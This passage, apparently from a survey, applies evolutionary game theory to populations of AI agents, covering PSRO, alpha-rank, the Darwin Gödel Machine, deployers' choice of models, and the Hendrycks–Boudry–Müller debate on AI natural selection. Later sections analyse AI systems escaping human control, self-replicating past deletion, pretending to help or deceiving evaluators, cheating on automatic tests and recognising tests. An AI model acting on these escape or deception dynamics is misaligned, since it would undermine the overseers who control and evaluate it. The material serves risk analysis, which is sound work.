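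One of the rules Lanctot and colleagues tried for step 2 was the replicator equation with a minimum share for every policy. They found that a version of this rule worked best for reducing how much an opponent could exploit the agents in a small poker game. Their best minimum in that game was 0.4 divided by the number of policies. With ten policies, none could fall below 4%, so selection could never eliminate a policy that might be useful later.

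They also measured how much worse agents do with partners from a different training run. In a game of laser tag on a small map, pairs trained by independent reinforcement learning in the same run had an average combined score of 30.44. Pairs from separate runs, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. With a faster approximation of PSRO, the loss was 5.5%. On the largest map, the approximation reduced the loss from 71.7% to 15.0%. In a game of collecting apples, where agents hardly need to respond to each other, there was almost no loss with either method.

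### Ranking agents with alpha-rank

The methods so far train agents. Alpha-rank, which Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, developed at DeepMind and two universities, ranks agents that already exist. They demonstrated it on Go, poker and simulated football. It imagines a population of m individuals that all use one strategy until a single mutant appears. Individuals then copy one another by the Fermi rule, and the mutant takes over with probability

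ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ))/(1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

where Δ is the mutant's payoff advantage and α is the strength of selection. This is the Moran formula from earlier with e^(αΔ) in place of r. The method calculates these probabilities for every pair of strategies, then works out what share of the time the population would spend on each strategy in the long run. A strategy's share of that time determines its rank.

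In rock-paper-scissors, the population spends exactly a third of the time on each move. At almost any moment everyone is playing the same move, so the equal thirds don't describe a mixed population. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, then with the paper's values of α = 0.1 and m = 50, a lone Paper player takes over a population of Rock players with probability 18%, compared with 2% for a neutral mutant.

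That follows from the assumption that mutation is extremely rare, which limits a population to two strategies at a time. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), a more recent application, keeps this assumption. The assumption makes large rankings practical but fits deployed models poorly. Several versions are often in use at once, and the order in which two types would replace each other doesn't determine the outcome when five compete.

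Alpha-rank can also produce a different winner or loser from the replicator equation for a reason unrelated to mutation. In its single-population version, two individuals play each other and then compare their scores from that one match. Applied to the three-persona matrix of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, with the same α and m as above, it gives these results:

| Persona | Share of time under alpha-rank | Average payoff with equal shares of all three |
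|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 57% | 1.97 |
| Deceptive | 34% | 1.59 |
| Neutral | 9% | 1.91 |

The deceptive persona ranks second even though it earns less than both of the others against every opponent. When it meets a neutral agent, it gets 1.69 and the neutral agent gets 1.55, so the neutral agent tends to copy it. The calculation leaves out the 2.33 that neutral agents earn with each other. In a symmetric zero-sum game, such as rock-paper-scissors, leaving out those matches doesn't change which of two strategies has the advantage, because two copies of a strategy average a draw. It matters a great deal in games where cooperation is possible. Alpha-rank's version with a separate population for each player compares strategies against the same opponent, which puts the deceptive persona last.

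### Language models that write the next generation

Recent systems use a language model to produce the variants. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It starts with an archive containing one coding agent, built on a language model whose weights never change. In each round, an agent from the archive examines its own failures and rewrites part of its code, such as its tools or the way it works through a task. The modified agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even when it scores lower than its parent.

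Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a test with several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These gains came from evolving the agent configuration, with no change to the model itself.

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring agents as parents but divides each agent's weight by one plus the number of children it already has. An agent with three children is therefore a quarter as likely to be chosen as an equally good one with none. Under the replicator equation, a successful type produces more offspring as it becomes more common. The Darwin Gödel Machine limits that advantage so that less successful branches get more attempts. This helps when an improvement requires a step that initially lowers the score. The best agent's line of descent included such steps.

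*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) uses PSRO with a language model to search for heuristics, which are practical rules for solving hard problems. As in the original method, each side keeps a growing collection of strategies and calculates a mix of them from their payoffs against the other side's collection. The language model's ability to propose good rules limits which mutants can appear, much as the training budget did for AlphaStar's exploiters.

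### The rules side by side

| | Heredity | Mutation | Clock | Fitness | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | Exact copy | None | Continuous | Payoff compared with the average | Same rate for all types |
| Population-based training | Learned weights and settings | Settings change by a fixed factor | Each member at its own time | Rank on a test score | Better members overwrite weak ones |
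| Capture the flag | Learned weights, rewards and settings | 5% chance of a 20% change in each value | At least 1,000 games between changes | Chance of winning | Winners overwrite losers |
| AlphaStar's league | Frozen copies are exact | Training; some agents restart | Time limits and win-rate targets | Affects matchmaking more than copying | None for frozen players |
| PSRO | Policies stay unchanged | A new policy trained to beat the mix | In rounds | Payoff sets a policy's weight in the mix | None |
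| Alpha-rank | Exact copy | Random and extremely rare | One comparison at a time | Payoff, through the Fermi rule | Individuals switch; lost types can return |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | The agent rewrites its code | In rounds | Test score, reduced for each child | None |

Of the methods in the table, only alpha-rank comes close to the standard assumptions, and it is the only one that doesn't build new agents. Engineers building better agents dropped exact copying, undirected mutation or death, and usually more than one of these. Their choices are good evidence that populations with other rules can work, and the ablations measure what some of those rules contribute.

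Population-based training and league training are weaker evidence about which agents will spread after release. In training, an engineer sets the rule that scores determine which agents are copied. Customers may instead copy a cheaper agent or keep the one they already have. Markets also don't repeatedly match an agent with the opponents it finds hardest, as league training can. If an opponent that always defeats an agent accounts for 1% of the agent's encounters, fixing that weakness raises its success rate by at most one percentage point, and its owner may never notice the problem.

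Another limit is that StarCraft and poker are zero-sum, so opponents have no reason to cooperate, whereas deployed agents often bargain or work together. The laser-tag experiment is more relevant to deployed agents because it tested agents with unfamiliar partners. Before releasing an agent, a developer can run the same kind of test by pairing it with other companies' agents and with the developer's own retired models, whose weights some developers keep. If the agent does well only with partners from its own training run, its payoffs in that run are a poor predictor of whether it will spread.

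## Models in which people decide which agents are copied

The imitation models described earlier assume that users copy somebody who is doing better. A company can also plan ahead by testing several AI models, predicting what its competitors will run and choosing a model that nobody uses yet. Some researchers therefore replace automatic reproduction with people's decisions, which they model either as moves in a game or as responses to what agents do.

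### The deployers' game

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes an upper game and a lower game. In the upper game, each deployer (a company or person who runs agents) picks a model. In the lower game, the chosen models play each other, which determines the deployers' payoffs. A strategy in the upper game is therefore a model, not a move such as Hawk or Dove.

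Mammadli and colleagues had ten open-weight models play one another in five games, with 300 runs per pairing. No model was best in every game. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, but it came second to last in Chicken, where each player dares or swerves and both do badly if both dare. Granite 4.1 3B, one of the two smallest models, came first in Chicken. The 8B version of Granite dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did.

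The researchers then tested automatic selectors, which choose a model each round without information about the opponent. The best, Thompson sampling, keeps an estimate of how well each model has done, draws a random value around each estimate and picks the model with the highest draw, so it still tries models with few results so far. The researchers scored selectors by net gain, which gives equal weight to the game result and to low running costs. In all five games, Thompson sampling beat three more elaborate selectors but scored below the best single model.

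Most of that shortfall can come from experimenting. In an auction game, Thompson sampling scored 73.4 out of 100 before costs, close to the 75.1 of a selector that knew its opponent in advance. Its net gain was 74.8, compared with 85.8 for the best single model, because it kept trying expensive models. A real deployer doesn't know the best model beforehand either, so it also has to pay to try different models. Each selector played each opponent in only one run of 300 rounds, so small differences between selectors may not be reliable.

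### When deployers look ahead

These selectors learn from past results. A deployer with foresight also considers what its competitors will do, so the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium of the upper game, in which no deployer can gain by being the only one to switch models. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, note that every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy. Not every Nash equilibrium strategy is an ESS.

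Suppose two deployers play the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 4. One runs a Hawk model and earns 2, and the other runs a Dove model and earns 0. If the Dove deployer imitates success, it switches to Hawk and both earn −1. If it foresees this, it keeps Dove. The Hawk deployer also has no reason to switch, since its payoff would fall from 2 to 1. This unequal outcome is therefore an equilibrium, although neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS. The ESS is an even mix of the two, and it describes a large population whose members meet at random. The unequal equilibrium fits a market with a few identifiable companies. A second equilibrium has the roles reversed, and the theory doesn't predict which company will run Hawk.

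A model that nobody runs can also affect the upper game, unlike a type with zero share in the replicator equation. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) calculated equilibria from 80,100 games between 13 language models, with a regulator who sets the rules of the market. In one example, the regulator wants fairness, and two deployers, Alice and Bob, earn 0.49 and 0.50. Then a new model appears. Alice would adopt it under the old rules, which would lower fairness, so the regulator changes the rules. Nobody then uses the new model, but Alice earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

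In some of Shapira and colleagues' settings, about three in ten of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other worked this way. Allowing the regulator to ban one model made the effect more common. The result depends on a regulator who recalculates the best rules after each release, and they don't claim that the effect has happened in a real market.

Foresight also leads people to consider payoffs over time, not just the final payoff. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn. Each firm chooses the speed that maximises its total profit, including profit earned during learning, with later profits counting for less. Final payoffs alone would give the firms no reason to prefer one speed, because the algorithms reach the same competitive outcome at any speed.

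The upper game sometimes leaves the prediction unchanged. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) considers language models that each instruct many players in a one-shot game. It proves that the overall play in equilibrium exactly matches the mixed Nash equilibria of the lower game.

Reaching equilibrium also requires a lot of information. In Mammadli and colleagues' experiments, a selector saw neither its opponent's choice of model nor what its other models would have earned. Deployers with so little information may behave more like the imitators in an evolutionary model.

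### Selecting goals by their results

Deployers choose an agent's goal as well as its model, and that goal can differ from their own. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021) examines when users do best by telling a learning agent what they really want, and what they tell it when misreporting serves them better.

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, introduced by Güth and Yaari in 1992, to study which goals spread. Each type is a set of preferences, and each individual chooses the action that best satisfies its own. But the number of copies depends on the material payoff, such as money, not on how well the preferences are satisfied. An agent that values fairness for its own sake therefore spreads only if valuing fairness earns its owner more.

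The outcome depends on whether others can see an agent's preferences. Take the same Hawk-Dove game, and suppose that ordinary agents care only about their own payoff. When two of them meet, each plays Hawk half the time and earns 0.5. Now one deployer commits its agent to always playing Hawk:

- If opponents can see the commitment, they play Dove, because fighting would earn them −1. The committed agent earns 2.
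- If they can't see it, they keep playing Hawk half the time. The committed agent earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = 0.5, the same as an ordinary agent.

Being seen is worth 1.5 per encounter. If opponents recognise the commitment only 20% of the time, a rare committed agent still earns 0.8.

Other deployers then have a reason to copy it. Two visibly committed agents fight whenever they meet, so if a share h of agents is visibly committed, those agents earn 2(1 − h) − h = 2 − 3h. Ordinary agents earn 0.5(1 − h). These payoffs are equal at h = 60%, where every agent earns 0.2, less than half of what agents earned before the first commitment.

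Visible preferences can also help cooperation. In the stag hunt with a barrier of one quarter, suppose newcomers hunt stag with each other and hare with everybody else. They earn 4 against each other and 1 against residents, who always earn 1. At 1% of the population, newcomers average 1.03, so they spread and the barrier disappears. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed in 2007 that, more generally, a population with visible preferences can be stable only if no other strategy would give everyone more when all used it. They also showed that when preferences are hidden, stable populations play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as selfish players would.

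In another family of games that Alger and Weibull review, generosity spreads if one player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, and spite spreads if one player's effort makes the other's less worthwhile. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) applies the approach to AI that people adopt, and likewise finds that moral AI is valuable as a commitment when others can observe it. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), each agent follows a short written list of principles, and agents with more resources can make more copies of themselves.

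A commitment works only if opponents have good reason to believe it. A deployer can publish one system prompt and run another, or change the prompt during a negotiation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports experiments in which handing a decision to an autonomous agent worked as a commitment because people could no longer change course during the game.

### When people support the agents that help them

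Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let people and AI affect each other's growth. In each AI generation, which is one cycle of training and deployment, an instance either helps people, at a cost c in copies of itself, or spends everything on copying itself. With probability p, a failure hits every instance in a lineage at once, and people then restore some of them. They restore a helpful instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately people target their support. The average numbers of copies are:

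| | After a shared failure | In a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful instance | s·h_H + h_A | m(1 − c) |
| Self-directed instance | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A | m |

Here h_H is the number of copies that human restoration provides, h_A is the number an instance can restore without people, and m is the normal number of copies. If a share f of the lineage helps, its long-run growth rate is

I(f) = p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)].

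This is the Brennan-Lo model with help as the hedge. Helping costs copies in normal times but protects the lineage when all its instances fail together. If s is above one half, growth is highest at

f* = p/c − (1 − p)[(1 − s) + h_A/h_H]/(2s − 1),

or at 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. With p = 5% and c = 10%, selection favours these shares of help:

| Targeting accuracy | AI can't recover alone | AI's own recovery is 20% of human support |
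|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% |
| 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

People can also reward instances in normal times. If the reward is a share B of an instance's normal output, selection favours helping all the time when (2s − 1)B ≥ c, where s is the accuracy of targeting and c is the cost of helping. At 90% accuracy and a cost of 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This condition has the form of Hamilton's rule, with the targeting term 2s − 1 in place of relatedness.

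### How the incentive to help fails

**Poor targeting.** If people support all AI lineages equally, a lineage that helps them is at a disadvantage, because its competitors share the benefit without helping, so helping disappears. In the example above, helping disappears whenever accuracy is below about 74%. People may also restore the AI they like rather than the AI that helps them, as may have happened when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. Careful targeting also takes effort, and people who make no effort still benefit from it. Lo and Zhao show that selection then removes the people who target. They treat targeting as an inherited human trait, which would make the change slow, but companies have the same reason to leave the effort to others.

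Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances. If the AI population grows elevenfold, each instance gets one-eleventh as much support from people. If AI's own recovery started at 5% of the human support per instance, it is now 55%, although no agent has become better at recovering. Under perfect targeting, helping disappears when this ratio reaches about 53%.

**Growth without people.** A lineage that gets no human support and never helps grows at the rate

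γ_A = p log h_A + (1 − p) log m.

If γ_A is negative, shared failures repeatedly shrink the AI population, which raises support per instance again and allows helping to return. If γ_A is positive, the dilution of support eventually ends helping permanently. Lineages can also use resources for their own recovery. Once a unit of resources used this way restores more copies than a unit used for helping, selection eliminates helping.

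Some help may also be too little. Lo and Zhao assume that the human population grows at the rate

γ_H + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋],

where γ_H is growth without AI, Λ rises with the number of AI instances per person, and β₊ and β₋ are the benefit of helpful activity and the harm of self-directed activity. If Λ has no upper limit and the harm is half as strong as the benefit, at least a third of AI activity has to be helpful. The 31% in the table falls just short of that, despite perfect targeting. If AI can also outgrow people without their support, the human population in the model then declines to zero. If AI can't recover at all without people, this can't happen, because human decline weakens AI too.

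Penalizing unhelpful AI can fail if the penalty is too small or too large. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, evaluators are wrong 10% of the time, and instances can make themselves look helpful at some loss to themselves. Instances that really help win only if the penalty removes between 12% and 56% of an unhelpful instance's copies. A smaller penalty favors selfish instances, and a larger one favors instances that pretend to help.

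Two of the model's assumptions are especially doubtful. The first is that instances in a lineage choose independently, although copies of one model often give the same answer. If they all act alike, the lineage can't hedge, and selection favours either constant help or none. With perfect targeting and the same costs, selection then favours constant help only if AI's own recovery is below about 16% of human support, so the 31% in the table becomes zero. The second is that self-directed activity harms people. But revenue partly funds the copying of the model's instances, and customers usually pay for something they find useful, so any harm would have to fall mainly on others or appear later.

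### What researchers could measure today

| Model | Main inputs | Possible to measure now | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' game | Payoffs for every pair of models, running costs, deployers' aims | Payoffs and costs | How far ahead deployers look |
| Indirect evolution | Material payoffs, agents' goals, how visible the goals are | The effect of showing an agent's goals to its opponent | How often real opponents can check them |
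| Coevolution | Failure rate, cost of helping, targeting, recovery with and without people, effects on human growth | The accuracy of evaluations and perhaps the cost of helping | Failure rate and effects on human growth |

The deployers' game is the closest to practical use, but estimating its payoffs takes many runs. Mammadli and colleagues found that the share of differences they could detect between models levelled off at about 150 runs per pairing, and that in some games no number of runs they tried was enough.

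To test a model of indirect evolution, a researcher could reveal an agent's real instructions to its opponents in half of its games and compare its earnings with those in the other half. To predict which goals spread, the researcher would also need evidence that deployers copy the agents that earn more.

Lo and Zhao's model has the largest gaps. Nobody has a record of failures that wipe out every instance people don't restore, so p is a guess. Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. Selection favoured enough help for humans to survive in 2.4% of the combinations without rewards in normal times, and in 36.4% with a reward of 20% of normal output. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, but the comparison suggests that rewarding helpful agents in normal times matters more than rescuing them after rare failures.

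## Whether AI populations evolve by natural selection

In most of the models so far, people decide which agents run and which disappear. Lo and Zhao's coevolution model is a partial exception, because its AI instances can also restore themselves. More broadly, biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have been debating whether AI populations already evolve by natural selection and whether that makes them dangerous. They agree that AI systems meet the minimal definition, but disagree mostly about who controls reproduction.

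### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, later individuals retain some traits of earlier ones, and those traits affect how widely each kind spreads. The conditions don't require genes or births, and AI agents meet them. Many versions exist, developers build new ones from old ones, and some spread much further than others.

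Hendrycks adds that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will hand decisions to AI and relax their safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. He concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because even if some developers build altruistic agents, other developers' agents will outcompete them.

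In one of Hendrycks's examples, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. Other companies then copy it. Hendrycks expects this to happen quickly, because evolution depends on the number of generations, and AI systems could go through many in minutes.

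Whether more options lead to more copies depends on how often owners catch agents that break rules. Suppose owners catch a share d of rule-breakers before they leave any copies, and the rest leave 10% more copies per generation than agents that follow the rules. The rule-breakers' relative growth is then 1.1(1 − d), so they spread only if d is below 9%. If the rest leave 50% more copies, the limit is 33%. Hendrycks is right that selfishness can spread without any developer wanting it, but Lewontin's conditions hold whether d is above or below the limit, so they don't determine which way selection goes.

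### How Darwinian is AI evolution?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 reply, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI evolution meets Lewontin's conditions but argue that this proves little. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which places evolving populations along several dimensions. Most animals and plants are paradigm cases, and biologists drew their generalisations about selfishness from them. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because, although they copy themselves and some spread further than others, the copies don't vary.

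AI agents resemble the paradigm cases on some dimensions more than on others:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High but imperfect | Perfect for copied files, much lower for models trained on another model's outputs |
| Abundance of variation | Many small, random changes | Many fine-tuned versions of a few base models, mostly changed on purpose |
| Competition | One individual's offspring crowd out another's | Agents compete for customers and chips, though the supply of both is growing |
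| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes have small effects | Fine-tuning for one purpose can change many other traits |
| Dependence of success on an individual's own traits | High | Partial, since default settings, price and government orders also matter |
| Reproductive specialisation | Germ cells found the next generation and body cells don't | Developers copy stored weights, while running instances usually leave nothing behind |

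Boudry and Friederich add that AI developers borrow improvements from one another, so traits spread between lineages as well as within them. They consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, so AI systems can improve in large leaps, whereas species change gradually through small variations. They argue that the more an evolutionary process is directed by intelligent planning, the less Darwinian it is.

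AI systems might take code from unrelated systems and plan their own changes, which weakens the analogy with animals but doesn't necessarily make them safer. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved, without waiting for the right mutation. A language model might likewise work out what it needs to survive and find code that does it. Both abilities would make a population of AI systems adapt faster.

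### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich think domesticated animals are a better comparison. An essay published by Human Progress defines domestication as control over reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them mate, and feral if they escape and regain their autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them roam freely.

Domesticated animals still compete, since breeders choose some and reject others. Dog breeders have removed dogs that attack people, so this competition has made dogs docile. Pit bull breeders selected for aggression toward other animals, and their dogs became more aggressive toward other animals.

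The word "selfish" also has two meanings here. Biologists call a gene selfish if it spreads because of its effects on its own copying, whatever those effects are. The genes that make poodles fluffy are selfish in this sense, because people like fluffy dogs and breed more of them. It doesn't follow that poodles, or widely copied AI agents, are selfish in the ordinary sense.

### Breeders and ecosystems

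On April 20, 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on "evolvable AI" in *PNAS*. Its abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for selection and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral.

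The *PNAS* paper's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody sets a goal for them, and they have evolved parasites and parasites of parasites. The paper also describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that its agents reproduce according to their scores on benchmarks that people chose, which makes the system a breeding programme. He is right that people set the selection criteria, but the agents write the variants, so people control only part of the process.

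Self-copying can also arise without anyone designing it, even when people influence what spreads. Richards (2026), in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, started with random 32-byte programs. The programs changed at random and interacted in pairs, and those that passed a test of calculating a polynomial got more chances to interact. Both self-copying and correct calculation evolved. When Richards added penalties modelled on metabolism, programs became more likely to halt early during the test but skip the halt and copy themselves when interacting. Programs this small are poor evidence about language models, but the result shows that behaviour can come to differ between tests and reproduction without any intention to deceive.

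### Breeding for intelligence

The *PNAS* paper's main objection to the comparison with dogs is that breeders and AI developers select for different kinds of traits. A summary by Szathmáry's institute explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control their reproduction (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*). Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, doesn't make them better at escaping. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI system deceive people or escape. Breeders would call this a correlated response, meaning that selection for one trait also changes another.

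Boudry answers with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far surpass the best human players but are as easy to control as ever. Chess programs are a weak test, however, because playing better gives them no new way to copy themselves, whereas an agent with access to servers might gain one by getting better at programming.

His stronger, more general point is that the ability to escape and the tendency to try are separate traits, and breeders can push them in opposite directions. If the share of agents able to get past their controls rises from 10% to 40%, while the chance that an able agent tries falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share that escapes falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500. Whether selection makes AI harder to control therefore depends on how well developers can measure the tendency to try, which is harder to measure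 than the ability.

### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls how AI systems are bred, and think the process looks more like ecology than farming. Users, hobbyists and competitors all copy and modify open-weight models, and platforms may select for engagement or for getting past filters, even if the original developer selected for obedience.

Boudry points out that nobody centrally directed the breeding of dogs or crops either. Thousands of people made their own choices, and their different tastes produced many kinds of dog. He expects a similar variety of tastes to make it less likely that all AI agents become selfish.

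That works for traits customers disagree on, but if every customer wants a low price, all breeders select in the same direction. In the simulated market, for example, charging for tokens lowered accuracy although nobody had asked for wrong answers. Agents still compete when humans choose among them, and breeders can spread a trait that none of them wants. Boudry accepts that bred AI could do social harm, much like the cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. But he attributes this harm to people's aims, and when he argues that AI won't become selfish, he means that it won't develop drives like self-preservation and dominance.

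### The exchange of July 2026

*PNAS* published a shorter version of Boudry's essay as a commentary, along with a response by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding under full human control can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails badly once in 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times daily.

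In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but notes that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by their looks and behaviour with no knowledge of genetics. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because every copy of a model shares its faults, while a rare fault in a dog is confined to that dog. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested.

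Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people, which it could use to gain further abilities, including the ability to replicate with variation. Boudry, by contrast, thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they continue stories in the way their training text suggests. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, likewise attributes apparent self-preservation in AI to imitation and finds that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would produce such drives.

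Selection acts on what a behaviour does, however, so imitated deception can spread just as real deception can. Boudry says that a deployed model's future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone, but hiding a flaw can help a model pass evaluation. He also argues that deception lowers fitness because companies retrain models that deceive, but this applies only to deception that companies detect.

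Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. This dispute matters less for the most dangerous case, the release of self-replicating AI agents, because both sides want to ban it. They also agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and that it differs fundamentally from breeding. They disagree about how close it is and whether people could contain it.

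### Losing control of copying

Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and another in which models copied themselves by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that neither behaviour resulted from evolution. A single unauthorised copy is also not enough to make a population feral.

A disease spreads only if each case causes more than one new case on average, and a similar threshold applies to AI agents. Let R be the average number of copies that an agent makes without human permission before somebody deletes it. If R is below 1, the agents die out once people stop copying them, so people still control the population's survival. If R is above 1, the agents can spread without anyone's permission. To evolve, they would also need heritable differences, which most computer viruses lack.

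Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to *PNAS*, propose that regulators assess five properties before an AI system's release:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, code or other parts persist from one version to the next
- whether anything changes those parts, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification
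- what selects among the variants, such as test scores, market performance or evasion
- what it can reach, such as browsers, cloud servers or robots

They would also require developers to record the descent of prompts, memories and merged models, and ban agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Most of their thresholds are rules that a developer either meets or breaks. Estimating R would also measure how close a system is to spreading on its own, but testers would have to do this in a closed network, which may be easier or harder to spread through than the internet.

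Szathmáry's institute warns that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistance. This is correct, but stronger control also leaves less time for those traits to appear. Suppose 1,000 agents escape, each makes an average of 0.9 copies before it is deleted (R = 0.9), and one copy in 100,000 has a change that lets it evade deletion. The population makes about 9,000 more copies before dying out, so the chance that at least one evader appears is 9%. If faster deletion lowers R to 0.2, the population makes only 250 more copies, and the chance falls to 0.25%. Imperfect control can therefore work against a single escape, but over forty such escapes the chance of at least one evader would rise to about 10%.

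Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, offers evidence for and against this, since domestication can sometimes be reversed but can also leave an organism less able to thrive in the wild. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI hunting feral AI. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

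The comparison with parasites holds only while AI depends on people. Parasites that kill all their hosts die too, but AI systems that ran their own power stations and chip factories could outlast people. Such systems could also do harm without being selfish. Szathmáry's institute gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals even though it has no intelligence, and argues that an efficient self-copying system would eventually divert resources that people need.

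### Equations for bred and self-copying populations

The choice of model depends on who makes the copies and who designs the variants:

| Who decides on copies | Who designs variants | Suitable models |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | The breeder's equation for a trait, or the deployers' game for a few companies that plan ahead |
| People | AI | A model with human-set fitness and AI-set mutation |
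| AI | People or AI | A model of births and deaths while numbers are small, then the replicator-mutator equation |

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, develops the model in the middle row. If y lists the number of copies of each program, then

y(t + 1) = QF y(t).

F contains each program's fitness, the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Q contains the probability that each program designs each possible successor. People control F but not Q. Harris also assumes that designs never repeat, so the population moves along the branches of a tree instead of settling into a balance between selection and mutation.

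A program's long-run success then depends on the designs it leads to. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, and its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one copy each, A's line leads 3 to 1 after one generation, but B's leads 4 to 3 after three and 512 to 3 after ten. A developer who compared only the two original programs would wrongly expect A's line to be larger in the long run.

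Average fitness can fall forever in this model if every program designs a worse successor. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. But fitter programs aren't necessarily more useful. If deceiving evaluators adds 2 points to a program's score, selection favors that deception as much as 2 points of real ability, so both increase. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgment. That would remove one target for deception, although programs can also cheat on automatic tests, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment to what people do.

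AI agents that copy themselves fit the standard evolutionary models better than today's deployed agents do. Their payoff equals their number of offspring, because an agent that gets more computing power can run more copies of itself, and each running copy counts as an individual. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) would then describe a behaviour that resists invasion by agents that behave differently, without anybody choosing it. The models also assume that mutation is undirected, which would still be false if the agents designed their own successors.

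Real populations may be mixed, as cats are. Let hᵢ be the rate at which people add copies of type i, uᵢ the rate at which its agents copy themselves, and dᵢ the rate at which people remove them. The type's growth rate is

gᵢ = hᵢ + uᵢ − dᵢ,

and its share changes at the speed xᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ), where ḡ is the population average. With u at zero for every type, this is a bred population, and with h at zero it is an ecosystem.

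Escaped agents' share of the population is a poor warning of escape, because it can fall while their number grows. Suppose people add ordinary agents at 50% a month and remove them at 10%, so their number grows at 40%. A thousand escaped agents among a million copy themselves at 30% a month, and people delete them at 20%. Within a year, the escaped agents' share falls from 0.1% to about 0.003%, while their number more than triples. The replicator equation correctly predicts that their share will fall, but their R is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so they would keep spreading even if people stopped running every other agent.
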